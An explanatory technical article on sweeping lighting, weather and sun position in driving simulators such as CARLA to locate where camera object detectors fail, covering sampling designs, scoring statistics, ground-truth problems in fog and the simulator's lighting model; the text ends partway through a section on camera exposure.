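# Lighting, weather and time-of-day sweeps for finding camera detector failures in driving simulators

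## What a lighting and weather sweep is

A lighting and weather sweep tests the camera software of automated cars. A simulator renders one driving scene many times, and between renderings the tester changes only the light or the weather, such as the height of the sun or the thickness of the fog. The tester then looks for the settings at which the software stops detecting objects that are still in the scene.

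*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a sweep run at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A car drives along a straight road towards a stop sign at a steady 30 miles per hour, then repeats the drive under a lower sun or in thicker fog. Cloud, rain, fog and the two angles that set the sun's position each take three values, which makes 243 combinations. Each drive yields a curve of the software's confidence in the sign plotted against the distance left to it. On a clear day the curve rises early and stays high. The car needs 25.55 metres to stop on a dry road, so if the curve rises only at 12 metres, the drive counts as a failure even though the software eventually detected the sign.

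The software under test is a *detector*, a neural network that takes a camera image and returns a list of objects, each with a box around it, a class such as "car" or "stop sign", and a *confidence* between 0 and 1. Confidence looks like a probability, but a detector that returns 0.9 is not necessarily right nine times in ten. The rest of the car's software needs a yes or a no, so engineers set a *detection threshold* and discard every box below it. Raising the threshold removes more false alarms but also discards more real objects. Because of the threshold, a gradual change in the weather can cause an abrupt failure. If the threshold is 0.75 and the confidence for a stop sign falls from 0.95 to 0.80, the sign is still detected, but a further fall to 0.70 means its box is discarded.

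To score a detector, the tester compares the boxes it draws with the *ground truth*, the simulator's record of which objects are in the scene and where. *Recall* is the share of those objects that the detector finds. If twenty cars are in view and it finds fifteen, recall is 0.75. *Precision* is the share of its boxes that match an object in the scene. If the detector also draws three boxes that match nothing, precision is 15/18, or about 0.83.

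Precision and recall both depend on the threshold, so *mean average precision* (mAP) combines results across thresholds. For one class of object, the tester lowers the threshold step by step from 1 to 0. Recall rises as the detector finds more objects, and precision usually falls as it reports more false boxes. The area under the curve of precision against recall is the average precision for that class. The mean over all classes is the mAP, which also runs from 0 to 1. It is useful for ranking detectors but rather blunt for a sweep, because it pools near objects with far ones and doesn't show how the detector performs at the threshold the car actually uses. In *Perception Characteristics Distance*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that a score based on distance separated weather and lighting conditions that the traditional scores did not.

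### Where the sun is

Two angles describe the sun's position in the sky. The *sun altitude* is the sun's angle above the horizon. It is 0 degrees at the horizon, 90 degrees straight overhead and negative after sunset. The *sun azimuth* is the sun's compass direction.

The sun's altitude controls the length of shadows. An object of height *h* on flat ground casts a shadow of length *h* / tan(altitude), so a pedestrian 1.8 metres tall casts a shadow of 1.8 metres when the sun is at 45 degrees and about 10 metres when it is at 10 degrees. The effect of the sun's azimuth depends on where the camera points. If the two directions match, a low sun shines into the lens. If they differ by 180 degrees, the sun is behind the car and lights the faces of the objects in front, and if they differ by 90 degrees, it lights them from the side. If a sweep reports azimuth without the heading of the road, readers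 therefore can't tell where the sun was relative to the camera. This is easy to overlook in CARLA, where azimuth 0 is an arbitrary north, according to CARLA's *Python API reference*.

The sun's altitude and azimuth also set the time of day. In *CARLA 0.9.8 release*, an announcement from the simulator's team, sergi-e (2020) sets the altitude to 30 degrees for morning, then keeps that altitude and changes the azimuth to 220 degrees for evening. Night begins when the altitude drops below 0. CARLA's weather settings don't include a date or latitude, so a tester can choose a sun position that never occurs in a given city. For example, the documentation equates an altitude of 90 degrees with midday, but the sun in Paris never rises above about 65 degrees. MathWorks' *sim3d.environment.WeatherConfiguration*, which controls the weather in a different simulation package, has an optional geospatial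 mode for the sun.

### The settings in CARLA

Most published sweeps use CARLA, so the conditions researchers have tested depend largely on its controls. CARLA's source code defines fourteen weather settings, and the newer version, built on the game engine Unreal Engine 5, has the same fourteen with the same default values.

| Setting | Range | Default | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudiness | 0 to 100 | 0 | Cloud cover, which also dims the sun |
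| Precipitation | 0 to 100 | 0 | Intensity of the falling rain |
| Precipitation deposits | 0 to 100 | 0 | Puddles on the road |
| Wetness | 0 to 100 | 0 | How wet the road surface looks |
| Wind intensity | 0 to 100 | 0.35 | Slant of the rain, movement of leaves and clouds |
| Sun azimuth | 0 to 360 degrees | 0 | Compass direction of the sun |
| Sun altitude | -90 to 90 degrees | 75 | Height of the sun, and so day or night |
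| Fog density | 0 to 100 | 0 | Thickness of the fog |
| Fog distance | 0 metres upwards | 0 | Distance from the camera at which fog starts |
| Fog falloff | 0 upwards | 0.2 | How closely the fog hugs the ground |
| Scattering intensity | 0 to 100 | 0 | How much light contributes to the fog's own glow |
| Mie scattering scale | 0 to 5 | 0 | Haze from large particles, with halos round lights |
| Rayleigh scattering scale | 0 to 2 | 0.0331 | Scattering by air molecules, which colours the sky |
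| Dust storm | 0 to 100 | 0 | Strength of a dust storm |

The settings are independent of one another. Turning up the rain does not create puddles or wet the road, and users have to script realistic combinations themselves, according to the documentation. This lets a tester separate the effect of falling drops from the effect of reflections on wet asphalt, which is impossible in real rain. But a tester can also run many drives in heavy rain on a dry road without noticing.

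The weather settings in CARLA change the camera image but not the vehicle physics. A wet road has the same grip as a dry one, so researchers who want longer braking distances in rain have to calculate and add them. Most of the settings also have no physical unit. For example, a fog density of 50 is half of the slider's range, but you can't work out a driver's visibility in metres from that number alone.

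### Why testers use a simulator

On a real road, nobody can change the weather while keeping everything else the same. Foggy photographs come mostly from certain places and months, and they show the traffic typical of those places and months. If a detector scores worse on them, the cause may be the fog, or the cars may have been further away. Distance alone can make detection considerably worse. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that in a CARLA experiment on pedestrians, detection fell with distance as well as with fog.

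In a simulator, the tester can hold every car, pedestrian and camera in place and render the scene again. This produces *paired frames*, images that differ only in lighting or weather. If the detector finds a cyclist at noon but misses the same cyclist at dusk, in the same pose and at the same distance, the change in light caused the miss. CARLA helps keep the frames comparable by drawing its puddles from a fixed noise pattern, so they appear in the same spots every time.

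The other reason to use a simulator is that it can label images automatically. People have to draw the boxes on real photographs by hand, and they disagree about cars that are half hidden. Cao and Ramezani (2022), in *Data generation using simulation technology to improve perception mechanism of autonomous vehicles*, point out that bad weather makes the shortage of labelled images worse, because storms are rare and collecting data in them puts the test cars in danger. A game engine already holds the position of every object. Cao and Ramezani turn those positions into labels by taking each car or pedestrian within 120 metres, projecting the corners of its three-dimensional box into the image, and comparing depths to check whether something stands in front. They keep the object if more than two corners are unobstructed and it is more than 25 pixels tall.

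None of this checks whether the object is still visible in the camera image. A car deep in fog stays in the ground truth unless the tester removes it, and missing a car that the fog has hidden is hardly a detector failure.

Physical testing is an expensive alternative to simulation. The images used in *Perception Characteristics Distance* come from the Virginia Smart Roads, a test facility where towers 10 metres apart produce rain and operators control the lighting. The water and optics are real, but the images cover only one stretch of road.

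### Where the method comes from

Gaidon, Wang and colleagues built the first well-known set of paired driving videos for *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis* (2016). They used a game engine to rebuild five drives from KITTI, a standard collection of real street videos filmed in Karlsruhe, Germany, with the cars and the camera following their original paths. They matched the virtual sun to the real one by eye, comparing brightness and shadows. Then they rendered each drive again in morning light, at sunset, under overcast skies, in fog and in heavy rain, and twice more with the camera turned 15 degrees, once to each side. The collection, Virtual KITTI, has about 17,000 frames.

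Gaidon and colleagues ran a car detector trained on real, mostly sunny images on the whole dataset and fed its detections to two programs that track cars from frame to frame. In the plain copies, the detector's recall was 87 or 88 percent, depending on the tracker. Fog lowered recall by 43 to 54 points, rain by 9 to 11, sunset by about 6, morning by 4 to 5 and an overcast sky by 3 to 4. Precision hardly changed in fog, so the problem was missed cars rather than false detections, which is a reason to look at recall first in a sweep.

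Virtual KITTI was a fixed set of videos, so anyone who wanted a lower sun or thinner fog had to build it. CARLA let users change the weather from a program. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, released it with two kinds of light, midday and sunset, and nine kinds of weather, for 18 combinations. It also gave users the exact position and bounding box of every moving object. Continuous settings came soon after. An early edition of CARLA's *Python API Reference* lists six, including the two sun angles but not fog. The 2020 release that sergi-e announced added fog, road wetness and night. With continuous settings, a tester could look for the sun angle at which a detector starts to fail, rather than only compare midday with sunset.

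### Two questions about any sweep

A sweep of one detector can't show whether other detectors would fail in the same conditions. Gaidon and colleagues tested a single detector trained on sunny streets. A large drop in its performance in fog might reflect that training more than the fog itself, and a detector trained partly on foggy images might lose much less. If detectors with different designs and training all fail in the same range of settings, the condition itself is the more likely cause, at least in the simulator.

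The other question is how much of the result comes from the simulator's model of light. Gaidon and colleagues checked their virtual world against the real one, and the main tracking score differed by less than half a percentage point on average between the real drives and the virtual copies. This check is weaker than it sounds because they tuned the trackers with a formula that rewarded a small gap. It also covered only the original conditions, since nobody had filmed those drives in fog. They generated the fog with a formula and the rain with a simple particle effect that did not model how drops on a lens bend light.

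*Virtual KITTI 2* (2020) provides direct evidence that the renderer matters. It rendered the same drives with newer graphics and repeated the tracking test, and the changes in lighting had a smaller impact. CARLA also simplifies lighting. In its source code, the factor that dims the sun as it sinks never falls below 0.05 of its overhead value, while a note beside it puts the real figure for a sun on the horizon at 0.004. By that factor alone, the simulated sun at the horizon is more than twelve times too bright relative to noon. A CARLA sunset is therefore easier for a detector than a real one in that more light reaches the road, but it may be harder in that the sun shines more strongly into the lens.

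## How a sweep is designed and scored

The scene for a sweep can be very simple. In *Speed control methods for autonomous vehicles at the boundaries*, Guo (2025) picked two long straight roads on each of nine CARLA maps and put a camera at one end of each road. Guo then placed a single red car in front of the camera at distances from 5 to 120 metres, in steps of 5. Guo repeated the series by day, under cloud and at night, each time with fog, with rain or with a wet road, at intensities from 5 to 100 in steps of 5. That makes 3 lighting conditions × 3 weather conditions × 20 intensities × 24 distances = 4,320 images for every road.

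Scoring is easy because each image contains one object at a known distance, but this simple design leaves out some conditions. Guo chose a red object because red stands out, so a grey car might disappear in fog at a shorter distance. The sweep has twenty levels of fog but only two sun positions, 45 degrees above the horizon and 45 degrees below it, so it doesn't test sunset.

### Fixing the scene and choosing the levels

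Moving traffic is more realistic but harder to repeat. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* reports small differences between runs even with fixed random seeds for everything that moved in its CARLA scenes. A simple precaution is to run the clear-weather scene twice and compare the scores. Any difference is noise, and a weather effect of the same size means little. Testers also have to let the lighting settle after each change before they save a frame.

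The camera's resolution and field of view also need to be held constant, because they determine how many pixels an object spans. In an image 1,920 pixels wide with a 90-degree field of view, an object of width *w* at distance *d* spans about 960 × *w* / *d* pixels. A car 1.8 metres wide therefore spans 58 pixels at 30 metres and 14 pixels at 120. Detection distances in the same fog will be longer with a higher-resolution camera or a narrower field of view, so results from different cameras aren't directly comparable.

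Evenly spaced levels on a slider may not produce even changes in what a driver would see, and some steps may change nothing. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) noticed that their flight simulator seemed to draw no rain until the setting reached about 25 percent. Six levels spread evenly from 0 to 100 would therefore have included two without rain, at 0 and 20. Defining levels in physical units helps with this problem. ASAM's *Class Weather*, part of an industry format for describing driving scenarios, defines fog by its visual range and cloud by the number of eighths of the sky it covers. CARLA users have to measure such quantities themselves and then pick slider values to match.

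### From boxes to a map of failures

The detector runs on every frame, and a program compares its boxes with the true ones. The usual measure is *intersection over union*, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that don't overlap score 0. A score of 0.5 or above commonly counts as a match, though stricter tests require 0.75. Each true box can have only one match, so a second box on the same car counts as a false detection. A true box without a match counts as a miss.

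This rule is stricter for distant objects. If the detector's box for the 14-pixel car is the right size but 5 pixels too far to the left, the overlap is 9/19, or 0.47, and the car counts as missed. For the same car at 30 metres, a 5-pixel error barely changes the overlap. Some long-range misses in a weather sweep are therefore cars that the detector found but boxed inaccurately, which matters less to a driver than a car it never reported. Rescoring with a lower required overlap shows how many misses are of this kind.

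Recall also doesn't count false detections. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* includes examples in heavy fog where the detector gave confidence scores as high as 0.8 to pedestrians who weren't there.

The last step is to arrange the scores by setting. Each combination of settings is a *cell*, and the tester colours the cells by recall or detection distance, usually two settings at a time. A block of neighbouring bad cells is much better evidence of a failure region than scattered bad cells, which can arise by chance. In a grid of 243 cells, a test with a 5 percent false alarm rate will flag about 12 cells by chance, and most of these will be scattered.

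### Grids

A full grid renders every combination of the chosen levels. Five settings at three levels each make 3⁵ = 243 scenes, and at ten levels each they make 10⁵ = 100,000. In *ANTI-CARLA*, Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues (2022) ran 100 randomly chosen test drives in CARLA on one desktop computer in 140 minutes on one map and 325 on another. At that pace, the smaller grid would take about 6 to 13 hours and the larger one about 97 to 226 days. Rendering still images is faster than running drives, and several computers can share the work, but each added setting multiplies the number of scenes by its number of levels.

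A grid lets the tester isolate the effect of one condition. Each foggy scene has a counterpart with the same sun, cloud and rain but no fog, so the tester can measure the effect of fog and then check whether it grows at night. But a grid can miss failures that occur between its points. In the first grid that Vassilev and colleagues used, the sun is at about -10 degrees (night), 23 degrees or 57 degrees. It is never just above the horizon, where it can shine straight into a forward-facing camera, so a detector could pass all 243 scenes and still fail whenever the sun is low.

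A grid can easily miss the conditions that make a detector fail. Suppose a detector fails whenever the sun is within a certain 10-degree band of altitude and a certain 40-degree band of azimuth, whatever the other settings are. The grid has 243 scenes but only nine sun positions, each repeated 27 times with different cloud, rain and fog. Its altitudes are about 33 degrees apart and its azimuths 120, so if the failure region is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance that a grid point falls inside it is (10/33.3) × (40/120), or about 10 percent.

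The obvious fix is to vary fewer settings and use more scenes for each. *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities* (2024) describes such a sweep of Openpilot, a driver-assistance program, in CARLA. One series varied only the fog, from 5 to 100 percent, in the heaviest rain CARLA offers. Another varied only the sun's position, over altitudes from 0 to 90 degrees and the full circle of azimuths. With steps of 10 degrees, a sun sweep like this needs about 360 scenes and can't miss the failure region in the example. But it won't reveal a failure that occurs only when the sun is low and the road is wet.

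### Random and evenly spread samples

Random sampling gives every setting a fresh value in every scene. The failure region in the example fills 1.1 percent of the space of sun positions (10 of 100 degrees of altitude, times 40 of 360 degrees of azimuth). The chance that at least one of 243 random scenes lands inside it is 1 - 0.989²⁴³, or about 93 percent, a big improvement over the grid for the same rendering time. As a rule of thumb, a tester who wants a 95 percent chance of hitting a region that fills a share *v* of the space needs about 3/*v* random scenes.

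However, random points clump and leave gaps. A *low-discrepancy* sequence spreads them more evenly. The Halton sequence, a popular one, repeatedly divides each setting's range by a prime number, with a different prime for each setting. For the first setting, it gives the midpoint, then the quarter points, then the eighths. For sun altitudes from -10 to 90 degrees, the first four values are 40, 15, 65 and 2.5, so the sun is already close to the horizon in the fourth scene.

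With both methods, a miss is hard to trace to one setting, because two random scenes usually differ in every setting at once. Testers can address this by rendering each scene again in clear noon light, which doubles the number of renders, or by following the random stage with a targeted one.

Fremont and colleagues used a two-stage sweep to test TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a runway using a camera. To measure how often it failed, they first simulated about 4,000 runs with random starting positions, times of day, clouds and rain. The aircraft reached the line and stayed near it in only 55.2 percent of them. Steering was poor in the early morning, which dim light could explain, but also at two or three in the afternoon under a clear sky. The images suggested that the aircraft's own shadow caused the afternoon errors, because it moved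 into view after noon. To test this, they cleared the sky, fixed the aircraft's position and varied only the time of day, choosing the values with a Halton sequence. In the afternoon the errors rose and fell as the shadow crossed the image. These fluctuations stopped when they switched off shadows in the simulator, which showed that the shadow was the cause.

These tests were written in Scenic, a programming language for describing scenes with ranges and probabilities, such as "a car somewhere in this lane, between 5 and 8 metres behind another". The computer then generates concrete scenes that fit the description. Scenic's CARLA version gives access to the simulator's weather settings, so a few lines can define a weather sweep. *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network* (2019) applies Scenic to a car detector in the game Grand Theft Auto V and includes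 weather among the features that might explain a failure.

### Guided search

A guided search uses the results so far to choose the next settings. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a toolkit that draws scenes from Scenic and offers random sampling, Halton sampling and two guided methods. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (2021) extends the combined tools, which also work with CARLA.

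*Cross-entropy* sampling draws a batch of settings from a broad distribution, keeps those on which the detector performs worst, shifts the distribution towards them and draws again. *Bayesian optimisation* fits a statistical model to the scores so far and picks the next setting where the predicted score is bad or very uncertain. Both work best with a score that changes gradually, such as the detector's confidence for a stop sign or the distance at which it detects the sign. A hit-or-miss score doesn't show whether the search is getting closer to a failure.

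Ramakrishna and colleagues compared random sampling with a simple guided search in CARLA. Their guided search draws settings at random until a drive goes badly, then tries similar settings. They tested a complete driving program that steers from camera images, so a failure meant a collision, a traffic violation or an unfinished route. On one map, random sampling found 13 failures in 100 drives and guided search found 21. On the other map, the counts were 17 and 27. The failures from guided search also clustered, mostly in heavy rain and at dusk, which made their causes easier to guess.

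The search targeted failures, so the 21 percent should not be read as a failure rate. The clusters also need careful interpretation, because a method that keeps sampling near each failure it finds will produce clusters even if there are equally bad regions it never visited. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) identifies this as the main drawback of methods that search for failures, which tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored. Dreossi and colleagues recommend random or Halton sampling for variety, and guided sampling for producing many similar failures quickly, for example to retrain a network.

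*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) accordingly treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks. *Importance sampling* connects them. If *q(x)* is how often the search picks setting *x* and *p(x)* is how often *x* occurs on real roads, each failure counts with weight *p(x)*/*q(x)*:

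P(failure) ≈ (1/N) × Σ fail(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here fail(xᵢ) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If the search picks a low sun ten times as often as it occurs, each failure under a low sun counts as a tenth of a failure. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) aims to get all three answers from one procedure by modelling where the failures lie and then weighting the result by likelihood.

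Choosing *p(x)*, the distribution of conditions, is the hard part. Even plain random sampling gives a failure rate only for the distribution the tester chose. Sampling evenly across CARLA's weather sliders, for example, produces thick fog as often as thin fog, unlike real weather. A statement such as "the detector fails in 13 percent of conditions" therefore means little without the distribution used.

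| Method | What it supports | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Full grid | Effects and interactions of settings, at the levels tested | Anything about the gaps between levels |
| Random or Halton sample | A failure rate for the chosen distribution of settings | The cause of a single failure |
| Guided search | The existence of failures, with examples | How common failures are, or that none exist elsewhere |

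### How far to trust a cell

A cell with few frames gives a shaky score. Suppose a detector finds the pedestrian in 16 of 20 frames, a recall of 0.80. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, puts the true recall between 0.58 and 0.92 with 95 percent confidence:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1-p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with p = 0.80, n = 20 and z = 1.96

With 160 of 200 frames, the interval narrows to between 0.74 and 0.85. Even a perfect score on 20 frames leaves uncertainty, because a detector with a true miss rate of 14 percent still has about a 5 percent chance of making no misses. By the same interval formula, the 13 failures that Ramakrishna and colleagues counted in 100 random drives are compatible with a true failure rate of 8 to 21 percent.

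Consecutive video frames are not independent, although all of the above assumes they are. At 30 miles per hour and 20 frames per second, a car moves 67 centimetres between frames. The camera records the same sign from almost the same place, so a detector that misses it in one frame will probably miss it in the next. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size, *n* / (1 + (*m* - 1)*r*), where *n* is the total number of frames, *m* is the number of frames in each drive and *r* is the correlation between frames of the same drive. Ten drives of 50 frames make 500 frames, but with a correlation of 0.5 they carry about as much information as 20 independent ones. The confidence interval for a recall of 0.80 is therefore much wider than it would be with 500 independent frames.

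Adding roads, vehicles and pedestrians improves a sweep far more than adding frames from the same approach. In *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) collected real driving images in bad weather and chose images at least 20 seconds or 50 metres apart within each recording. Testers can do the same in a simulator, or treat each drive as one observation.

Paired frames recover some of the precision. Suppose a detector finds 160 of 200 separate objects at noon and 140 of the same 200 at dusk, losing 24 and gaining 4. The two Wilson intervals overlap slightly, but the paired results give stronger evidence of a drop because they show which objects changed. If losses and gains were equally likely, the chance of 28 changes splitting at least that unevenly would be about 1 in 5,500.

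### Objects that the weather has hidden

Ground truth becomes a problem in fog and darkness because the standard method, described in CARLA's *Bounding boxes*, labels every object within a chosen radius, whether or not the camera can see it. In *Improve bounding box in Carla Simulator*, Chaar, Raiyn and Weidl (2025) use the term "ghost boxes" for the resulting labels on cars hidden behind buildings.

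They fix this with CARLA's segmentation camera, which colours every pixel by the class of object it shows. They place it exactly where the ordinary camera is and keep a car's box only if at least 10 percent of the pixels inside it have the colour for cars. This works better than a simple depth check, which compares distances at the object's centre and so discards a car whose middle is behind a post. It can still fail when a visible car fills the box of a hidden car behind it. Guo noticed a related fault in drawing boxes directly around coloured areas, which can merge several neighbouring cars into one. An instance segmentation camera solves both problems by giving each object its own colour. CARLA now includes one, but before that, Lyssenko (2021), in *Instance Segmentation in CARLA*, had to work out which pedestrian each pixel belonged to by projecting the pixel back into the simulated world.

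These filters remove objects hidden behind walls but not objects lost in fog. According to Scenic's documentation, which repeats CARLA's own descriptions, the weather settings affect only the ordinary colour camera. Fog doesn't appear in the segmentation image, so a car that has faded completely into grey in the colour image keeps all its segmentation pixels and stays in the ground truth. Taking labels from visible pixels therefore solves only part of the problem in a weather sweep. In thick fog or deep darkness, the misses that lower recall include both objects that the detector overlooked and objects that left no usable trace in the colour image.

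A *contrast floor* can separate detector failures from cases where fog has hidden the car. The segmentation image shows which pixels belong to the car, so the tester can compare their brightness in the foggy frame with that of the surrounding pixels, and drop the car from the score when the difference is too small. If the car averages 118 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 and its surroundings average 121, the difference is about 2.5 percent. The tester has to judge where to set the floor. A large, faint shape is easier to make out than a small one with the same contrast, so a single value for all distances will be too strict for near objects or too lenient for far ones. A stricter check is to render the frame with and without the car. If the two images are identical, no detector could have found it.

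Human viewers offer a more meaningful limit. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose that a change to an image which doesn't affect people's answers shouldn't affect the machine's either. They showed about 2,000 people pictures of cars altered in one of eight ways, including lower contrast, changed brightness and artificial frost. They measured each change on a scale from 0 (no visible loss) to 1 (all useful information lost). For frost, their results imply that a system's accuracy shouldn't drop until the change exceeds 0.84, so a tester can count an earlier drop as a failure. But recognising a car in a picture is easier than spotting a small pedestrian at the edge of a road, so the numbers don't carry over to driving scenes.

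Sakaridis and colleagues labelled bad-weather images in two stages to record which regions people couldn't read reliably. Annotators first labelled the bad-weather image, leaving out whatever they couldn't identify with certainty. They then completed or corrected the labels using a photograph of the same place in good weather and the video around the original frame. Pixels whose label changed between the two stages formed a mask of the unreliable regions. The procedure took 3.3 hours per image on average because annotators labelled every pixel. A simulator can provide the clear version with little extra work, and boxes are much quicker to draw than pixel labels, so a similar check on a sample of frames from a sweep would be practical.

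A second sensor is a weak reference for judging a camera in a simulator. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, works in the dark because it supplies its own light. If it detects a pedestrian at night, that confirms the pedestrian is there, which is already recorded in the simulator, but doesn't show that a camera could have seen them. Lidar also performs poorly in fog. *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases* (2024) reports on a fog model added to CARLA's lidar. As the fog thickened, the measured points shrank to a small circle around the car, and reflections from the fog could replace those from real objects. A second sensor is more useful on real roads, where nobody has a complete list of what was there.

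It makes sense to report recall twice, once for all objects and once for those above the visibility limit. Recall above the limit measures the detector's performance, while recall for all objects also counts pedestrians the camera could not have seen, who are still at risk. If recall is high above the limit but low overall, the solution is a lower speed or another sensor, because retraining will not help.

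### From frames to braking distance

Per-frame recall gives every miss the same weight. For example, two detectors might each find a stop sign in 80 of the 100 frames of an approach, so both have a recall of 0.80. One misses the first 20 frames, when the sign is still far away. The other finds the sign early but loses it for 20 frames just when the car should start to brake, which is more dangerous because the car may brake too late.

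Scores tied to braking distance avoid this by asking whether the detector finds the object while the car can still stop. Vassilev and colleagues, whose pass mark is of this kind, calculate the stopping distance in metres as

*s* × *r* / 3.6 + *s*² / (250 × *f*)

where *s* is the speed in kilometres per hour, *r* the reaction time in seconds and *f* the friction between tyres and road. At 30 miles per hour with a reaction time of one second, the result is 25.84 metres on dry asphalt (*f* = 0.75) and 50.72 metres on wet asphalt (*f* = 0.25). A detector that reliably finds the sign from 40 metres passes in the dry and fails in the wet, even if the rain hasn't changed a single one of its detections. A sweep that uses the dry distance throughout will be too kind to rain.

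Guo extended the comparison by looking for the speed at which braking distance equals detection distance. The detection distance in Guo's sweep is the last 5-metre step before the first miss, counting outwards from the camera, so a detection at 100 metres doesn't count if the detector misses at 30. Guo took the braking distances from a separate physics program and measured them from the moment the brakes go on, which leaves out reaction time. For heavy rain, Guo used a friction coefficient of 0.4 and a detection distance of 45 metres, for a detector trained on bad weather in the same towns. By the formula above, those values allow about 67 kilometres per hour with no reaction time and about 55 with a reaction time of one second.

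Noise in individual frames also affects a distance score. With one image per step, a single odd miss at 25 metres cuts the score to 20. The variance that Guo reports for the detector in its home towns corresponds to a typical spread of about 10 metres between locations, which is twice the step size. The verdict also depends on values for speed, reaction time and friction that are unrelated to the detector. If testers publish the detections at every distance, others can recalculate the verdict for a faster car or a wetter road.

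## How the simulated camera turns light into an image

The detector works on pixel values, which CARLA computes in several steps. It lights the scene with a sun and a sky, calculates how much light each surface reflects towards the camera, sets the picture's brightness, compresses the brightness range to fit an ordinary image file and adds effects that imitate a lens. Some settings in these steps change the picture as much as the weather does, so the results of a sweep run with default settings also depend on those defaults.

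### Which engine is underneath

CARLA has two lines of releases, which light scenes differently. The 0.9 releases, including CARLA 0.9.8 of March 2020, run on Unreal Engine 4. In December 2024, *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!* (MattRoweEAIF, 2024) announced the move to Unreal Engine 5.5 and Lumen, its system for calculating bounced light while the simulation runs. The 0.10.0 changelog also lists a new post-processing configuration, so the two lines may produce different images from the same camera settings. *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025) presented an update to the older line, which still runs on Unreal Engine 4.26.

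The newer line has since moved to Unreal Engine 5.8, according to CARLA's documentation. That engine was released in June 2026 (Thacker, 2026, *Unreal Engine 5.8 is here*). CARLA's *Weather.cpp*, the code that applies the weather, also refers to version 5.8, so the current file is newer than CARLA 0.10.0. Its comments describe several lighting faults and their fixes.

| Version | Date | Engine | Light |
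|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9.8 | March 2020 | Unreal Engine 4 | Adds night and more weather settings |
| 0.10.0 | December 2024 | Unreal Engine 5.5 | Adds Lumen; older than the current weather code |
| 0.9.16 | September 2025 | Unreal Engine 4.26 | No Lumen |
| Current Unreal Engine 5 code | 2026 | Unreal Engine 5.8 | Lumen, with the fixes described below |

In November 2026, TIER IV (2026), the company behind the Autoware driving software, announced that it had contributed to CARLA 1.0. That version probably has the fixes, but a tester can check by searching the installed source code for the setting "LightingJumpSunDeg" and the function "PushWeatherToSky", which are part of the fixes.

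The faults in the newer line don't explain results from the older one. Ramakrishna and colleagues published their CARLA sweep in 2022, before any release on Unreal Engine 5, so the failures they found at dusk must have another cause. Guo's study appeared in 2025, when both lines were available, but it seems to have used the older line. It used nine maps, and the announcement of 0.10.0 mentions only two, a rebuilt Town 10 and a mine. Readers need the version number to tell which line a newer study used.

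### From the sky to the street

The simulated sun is a light with parallel rays. The *sky light* stands for everything else that arrives from above, and the engine produces it by capturing an image of the simulated sky and using that image as a lamp that surrounds the scene. A matte surface sends light to the camera in proportion to its reflectance and to the light that falls on it:

luminance = reflectance × illuminance / π

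The sun at 45 degrees contributes about 70,700 lux to a flat road (100,000 × sin 45°), and a clear sky might add 10,000. If the asphalt reflects 10 percent of the light, the sunlit road has a luminance of about 2,570 candelas per square metre, while a patch in shadow, lit only by the sky, has about 320. The shadow is about one-eighth as bright, but a pedestrian standing in it is still easy to see.

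Without the sky light, the shadow would be black. According to CARLA's code comments, the sky light was off by day at one stage in the Unreal Engine 5 line, so every shaded surface came out black under a sun of 100,000 lux. Switching it on did not help at first, because the sky image it captured was also black. A sweep on such a version would have shown the detector missing pedestrians in the shade. The comments also describe a related fault in the lamps, caused by a map-file setting that Unreal Engine 4 ignores and Unreal Engine 5.8 applies. This is another reason not to assume that older studies had these faults.

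Light also bounces off surfaces, so a sunlit wall brightens the pavement opposite. Lumen calculates this indirect light. The files that describe CARLA's sky used to multiply the sun's indirect light by 0.3 and the sky's by 5, except in Town 10, where the sun's multiplier was 3. These values flattened shadows and differed between maps, so the same pedestrian in the same shade could be easier to detect in one town than in another. The current code sets both multipliers to 1, the physically correct value, and lets testers replace the sky light with a measured panorama of a real sky.

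Clouds are harder to simulate. A thick cloud layer scatters sunlight many times and passes much of it on to the ground as soft white light, but the engine's cloud model loses most of this light and draws broken, dark, bluish clouds. The CARLA team compensates by making the clouds themselves glow in proportion to the strength of the sun. When it rains, the code cuts that glow to as little as a quarter and raises the sky light up to threefold, which darkens the sky but keeps the ground bright. In the code comments, the team justifies these numbers by how overcast and rainy skies look in real footage. Overcast scenes in the newer line are tuned to look right, so testers can't treat their light levels as measurements.

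### Exposure

*Exposure* is how much light the camera collects for a frame. Photographers express the combined effect of aperture and shutter time as an *exposure value* (EV):

EV = log₂(N² / t)

Here *N* is the aperture number and *t* is the shutter time in seconds. Raising the EV by 1, or one *stop*, halves the light that reaches the sensor, so brighter scenes need a higher EV.

CARLA's *Sensors reference* for the Unreal Engine 4 line lists a default aperture of f/1.4, a shutter time of 1/200 second and a sensitivity of ISO 100. These settings give an exposure value (EV) of log₂(1.4² × 200) = log₂(392), or about 8.6. A sunlit road needs about EV 15, for example f/16 at 1/125 second. At night, a street with lamps and traffic needs about EV 5 and a bright shopping street about EV 8, so CARLA's defaults would suit the shopping street.

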